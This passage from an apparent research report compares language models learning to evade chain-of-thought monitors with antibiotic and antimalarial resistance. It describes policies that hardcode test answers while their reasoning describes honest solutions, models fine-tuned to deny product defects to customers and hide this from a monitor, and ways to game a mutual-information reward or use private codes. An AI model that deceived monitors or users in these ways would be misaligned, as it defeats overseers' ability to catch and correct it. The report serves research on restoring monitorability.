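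In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT). They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their CoT contains. The ability to reason without a CoT and the ability to control it are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale.

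## The cost of evasion and the recovery of monitorability

There is little evidence that evasion fades once the monitor is removed from the reward. By contrast, stopping a treatment may be enough to reduce biological resistance to it, because resistance often makes an organism weaker when the treatment is absent. Additional training aimed at the chain of thought (CoT) looks more promising than removing the monitor alone, and in several experiments it restored much of the lost monitorability.

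### When resistance fades and when it persists

Biologists say that resistance has a fitness cost when it puts an organism at a disadvantage without treatment. By the replicator equation, the ratio of resistant to susceptible organisms shrinks after treatment stops if resistance has a cost, and stays the same if it has none. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) combined the results of studies on single resistance mutations in bacteria. The mutations generally had a cost, but the average cost was zero for several types of drug and several species.

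Chloroquine resistance in Malawi is a well-documented case of reversal. By 1993 the malaria drug was failing in as many as 57.8% of cases, and Malawi became the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to abandon it. According to *Azithromycin plus chloroquine*, field sampling in 2001 found no parasites with the main resistance marker, and in 2005 chloroquine worked in 79 of 80 treated children. Genetic evidence suggests that susceptible parasites had survived unnoticed in people without symptoms and then spread again.

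Resistance declined more slowly in Zambia. *The return of chloroquine-susceptible Plasmodium falciparum malaria in Zambia* reports that it fell from 95% in 2001 to 26% in 2006, and later to undetectable levels. Between 2001 and 2006, the ratio of resistant to susceptible parasites must have fallen by a factor of about 2.2 each year.

Pennings (2026) reports in *Drug resistance reversal* that British prescriptions of sulfonamide antibiotics fell by 98%, from around 3 million in 1991 to 77,000 in 1999, but resistance in *E. coli* was still as common in 2004 as before the drop. The resistance may not have put the bacteria at a disadvantage. The resistance gene may also share a plasmid with genes for resistance to other drugs, so that those drugs keep selecting for it. Or continued sulfonamide use in animals may have maintained it. Pennings set out to collect success stories and warns that failed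 attempts to reverse resistance may go unpublished.

A fitness cost can also disappear. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes an experiment in which Schrag and Perrot let streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* evolve without the drug. The bacteria stayed resistant because further mutations, called compensatory mutations, made up for the cost.

### Whether evasion costs a model anything

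In the earlier coding examples, an open hack earned 1 and an evasive hack earned 0.9, on the assumption that the disguise sometimes breaks the code. This fitness penalty of 0.1 is an invented value. By this report's analysis, it would make evasion fade slowly after the developer removes the monitor. If 99% of a policy's hacks were evasive at that point, then under the replicator equation that share would take about 92 units of training time to fall to 1%. It took only about 11 units to rise from 1% to 99% under the monitor. With a penalty of 0.01, the decline would take about 920 units, and with no penalty the share would not fall.

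Training could also teach the policy to write disguised hacks that don't break, much as a compensatory mutation removes the disadvantage of resistance. Even if evasion disappeared completely, open hacks would replace it, as in the refuge example without a monitor.

Researchers have measured how well models control their CoT, which is related to this cost but is not a direct measure of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their CoT, such as to avoid certain words, in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. The models complied less when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's compliance more than tenfold. This suggests that controlling the CoT may interfere with using it to think. But avoiding a word is different from concealing a hack,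 and later work at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can also improve this kind of control.

To test directly whether monitorability recovers, researchers could take a policy that has learned to evade a monitor, continue training it on the task reward alone, and track how many hacks the old monitor catches. The result would probably depend on the task. On the mathematics and Lean 4 tasks described earlier, the monitor missed most hacks even when it had never been part of the reward, so removing it from the reward would be unlikely to help.

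### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Instead of waiting for evasion to fade, a developer can reward the policy for writing a CoT that matches what it goes on to do. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here, it is the amount by which reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. Anwar and colleagues introduced it as a training objective in February 2026, and Anwar and Bakker developed it further in October. For each response in a GRPO group, the October version calculates:

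reward of response i = (1 ÷ length of o_i) × [ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) × Σ π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Here x is the prompt, z_i is the CoT of response i, and o_i is the output that followed it. The length of o_i is measured in tokens. The sum runs over the CoTs of all n responses in the group. The term π(o_i | x, z_k) is the probability that the policy would write o_i after CoT z_k. The reward is therefore positive when an output is more likely after its own CoT than after the average CoT in the group.

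Suppose a group has two responses with 10-token outputs, one a hardcoded program and the other a general solution. The table shows the reward for the hardcoded response in three cases, using invented probabilities.

| What the CoTs describe | Probability after own CoT | Probability after other CoT | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each describes its own program | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.047 |
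| Both describe the same general solution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each describes the other program | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.092 |

In the top row, ln(0.4 ÷ 0.25) is 0.47, and dividing by 10 tokens gives 0.047. A hack scores higher when its CoT admits the hack than when its CoT describes an honest solution. The calculation uses no monitor or labels, so the policy has no particular monitor to evade. The calculation also doesn't favour honest programs over hacks.

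### Why high mutual information is not enough

Anwar and colleagues prove that some mutual information between the CoT and the output is necessary for monitoring the CoT to help. If there is none, even a perfect monitor that reads the CoT can do no better than one that reads only the prompt. But a high value doesn't guarantee that the CoT helps, because the information may be about the wrong thing. If Y stands for whether the output is a hack, then

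I(output; CoT | prompt) = I(Y; CoT | prompt) + I(output; CoT | prompt, Y)

where I stands for mutual information. Only the first term on the right helps a monitor detect hacks. A CoT that settled every variable name in a program, but left open whether the program was general, would have high mutual information with the output and be useless for this purpose. The gain in accuracy from reading the CoT is at most the square root of twice the first term. If that term is 0.02, for example, the CoT can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

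A monitor may also fail to use information that is in the CoT. The policy could write its plans in a private code, so that the policy could predict the output from the CoT but the monitor could not. Or the CoT could state the plan clearly and the monitor could still misjudge it.

### Recovery after training against a monitor

Anwar and Bakker tested whether the objective could undo evasion that a policy had already learned. They trained three policies on the Python task with a CoT monitor in the reward, as in the February experiments, and kept the one that hacked most. They then trained it for another 3,000 steps using mutual information and a small reward for correct formatting, without the task reward or the monitor's verdict.

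The October method makes two changes to the original objective. It caps the highest rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative CoTs. It also limits how far the policy can change the outputs that follow a given CoT. The measure of change is the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the following over all possible outputs:

(new probability − old probability)² ÷ old probability

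If two programs are equally likely after a CoT, changing their probabilities to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.04, while changing them to 90% and 10% gives 0.64. The main experiment limited the divergence to 0.4. The limit makes it hard for the policy to invent a private code, because it would have to change which programs its existing CoTs lead to.

The next table gives results, as percentages, for four responses to each of 192 new problems. The monitor is the fixed one that the policy had learned to evade. The last column, calculated for this report, is the share of all responses that were hacks the monitor missed.

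| Policy | Hacking | Correct solutions | True positive rate (TPR) | False positive rate (FPR) | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 85 |
| Full method | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 17 |
| Reward for length only | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 62 |
| No cap on high rewards | 25.6 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 13.8 | 13 |
| No divergence limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 | 5 |

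The full method cut missed hacks by about four-fifths and more than quadrupled correct solutions, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. All five runs of the full method started from the same policy, so the recovery is repeatable for that policy but might not work as well for others.

Recovery also made the CoT more than four times as long, which alone could have helped the monitor. The length control rules this out, because the monitor still caught only 3.9% of hacks after the policy was rewarded for each CoT token until its CoTs were about as long. This control is also the closest thing to a test of whether evasion fades when the monitor is removed. Hacking fell somewhat, but the remaining hacks stayed almost as well hidden. However, there was no task reward in this control either, so even if concealment hurts task performance, that could not have pushed the policy away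 from it.

Length matters more when shortening the CoT caused the original problem. In another experiment, Anwar and Bakker trained gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly about hard science questions. The full method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the token savings. Rewarding length recovered slightly more but required longer CoTs.

Without the divergence limit, the Python policies hacked least, but they solved fewer than half as many problems as with the full method. Many of their outputs were ordinary failures instead of hacks. Across all runs, only 23% of the responses the monitor flagged were hacks, compared with 77% under the full method. On the science questions, removing the limit cut accuracy from 47% to 27% and made the CoT nearly four times as long, yet less monitorable.

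This limit restricts only the output that follows the CoT, so the policy is free to write a different CoT. The KL penalty in the coding experiments by Golechha, Black and Bloom also restricted the CoT, and it made misleading reasoning more common.

### Replacement and revelation

Monitorability can recover in two ways. The policy can stop hacking and write honest solutions instead (replacement), or it can keep hacking but show this in its CoT (revelation). Only replacement improves the model's behaviour, but revelation gives the developer a chance to catch the remaining hacks.

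Anwar and Bakker found both. To test for replacement, they gave CoTs from the recovered policies to the original evasive policy and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems with those CoTs and 12.0% with its own. The recovered policies solved 48.2% with their own CoTs. The evasive policy could therefore already turn an honest plan into working code, and recovery mainly made it write such plans.

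In this report's analysis, the recovery of monitorability resembles the return of chloroquine-susceptible malaria in Malawi, where the susceptible parasites had never quite disappeared. Honest behaviour must likewise survive somewhere in the policy if it is to replace evasion. If training against a monitor had destroyed the policy's ability to solve the problems, rewarding informative reasoning could not have brought back honest solutions.

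The evidence for revelation comes from comparing hacks of the same kind before and after recovery. Nearly all of the original hacks checked for the inputs used in the visible tests. The monitor caught 1.4% of hacks of this kind before recovery and 42.4% afterwards. On a problem about converting degrees to radians, for example, the original CoT gave the general formula, but the code returned stored answers for the two tested angles. After recovery, one policy submitted a similar hack but wrote in its CoT that it would handle only those two cases.

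The recovered policies still didn't reveal every hack in their CoTs. On a problem about finding the smallest number in a list, they hacked in 6 of 20 responses, and the monitor missed all six. In a separate sample, a language model judged whether each CoT agreed with the program that followed. The monitor caught 65 of 88 hacks when the CoT and program agreed and only 6 of 56 when they didn't, so most of its misses came from CoTs that still misdescribed the code.

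### Concealment learned from documents

A model can learn to hide its reasoning without being trained against a monitor. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned models on invented documents that taught them to conceal known product defects from customers. They then trained some of the models on further documents describing a monitor that reads the CoT for signs of concealment. After this training, undetected deception by gpt-oss-120b rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. According to Anwar and Bakker, the further documents also mentioned the threat of shutdown but contained no examples of hidden reasoning.

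As with drift, no penalty selected for this concealment, so removing a monitor from the reward could not reverse it.

The effect was weaker on a harder task in which the model had to reason more to steal login credentials. This may be because concealment is harder when a model needs its CoT. But Haskins reports that making the answer in the defect task depend more on the CoT did not make concealment harder. Haskins also expects the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning to vary between tasks.

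Anwar and Bakker reproduced the concealing model and applied their recovery method to it. They asked the model about 200 new product scenarios, 107 of which involved a real defect.

| Model | Denied the defect | Disclosed the defect | Share of denials the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the documents | 0.7% | 98.8% | 0% |
| After training on the documents | 55.6% | 17.3% | 39.5% |
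| After recovery | 24.5% | 74.6% | 93.1% |

Undetected denials fell from about 34% of the responses about real defects to under 2%. The drop again came from both replacement (more disclosures) and revelation (the monitor caught more of the remaining denials). A reward for length left the monitor's TPR at about 39%.

Behaviour improved less steadily than detection. Denials fell to 14% by step 500, then rose to almost 25% by step 700, with a large difference between the two runs. The share that the monitor caught kept rising. Without the divergence limit, the model disclosed every defect. In this case the limit preserved some of the dishonesty because it kept the policy close to its starting point, a model trained to deceive.

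Anwar and Bakker also tried to reproduce the concealment in two other models. One learned to deceive but not to hide its reasoning, and the other did not learn to deceive. Training on documents about monitoring therefore doesn't always produce hidden deception.

### Whether a policy could game the objective

A policy could raise its mutual information by copying its answer into the CoT. The copy helps a monitor that has to decide before the model acts, but it adds no information for a monitor that can read the output. Anwar and colleagues tested how readily a model would do this by telling gpt-oss-120b about the reward during 500 steps of training on science questions.

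| Prompt during training | CoTs with at least two copies of the answer | CoTs that openly planned to game the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Said that predictable answers earn reward | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Explained the estimator and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 1.1% |

Open plans to exploit the reward were rare, but copying was much more common with the second prompt than with the standard one, and the estimate of mutual information was about a quarter higher. A model that worked out the reward for itself might respond in a similar way. Anwar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that current models do not seem to game the objective and that mutual information differed little between prompts.

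Copying explains little of the recovery on the Python task. The recovered policies copied part of their output in about 35% of CoTs, but removing the copies lowered the monitor's TPR only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Among CoTs with no copies, the monitor caught 27% of hacks, still far more than before recovery.

A private code is harder to rule out. The divergence limit discourages new codes, but it compares the policy with the version that existed when recovery began. If that version already used a code, the limit would protect the code. Starting recovery before the policy has trained against a monitor for long would reduce this risk.

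### Whether recovery would last

Anwar and Bakker leave open how well the gains would persist through further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. This matters because recovery removed both the task reward and the monitor. If a developer restored them, hidden hacks would again receive more reward than failed honest attempts.

Evasion would also start from a much higher level than it did originally. After recovery on the Python task, about 17% of responses were still hacks that the monitor missed. If evasion had the same reward advantage as before, then under the idealised replicator equation, growing from 17% to 85% of responses would take about a fifth as much training as growing from one in a million to 85%.

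A developer could avoid some of this risk by making recovery the last stage of training, though any later update could undo it. Alternatively, the developer could keep the mutual-information reward throughout training, as in the February experiments, where it limited hacking even when the reward included the monitor. To compare the two approaches, researchers could resume training with both the task and monitor rewards after recovery, include the mutual-information reward in half of the runs, and use hidden tests to count the hacks the monitor misses.
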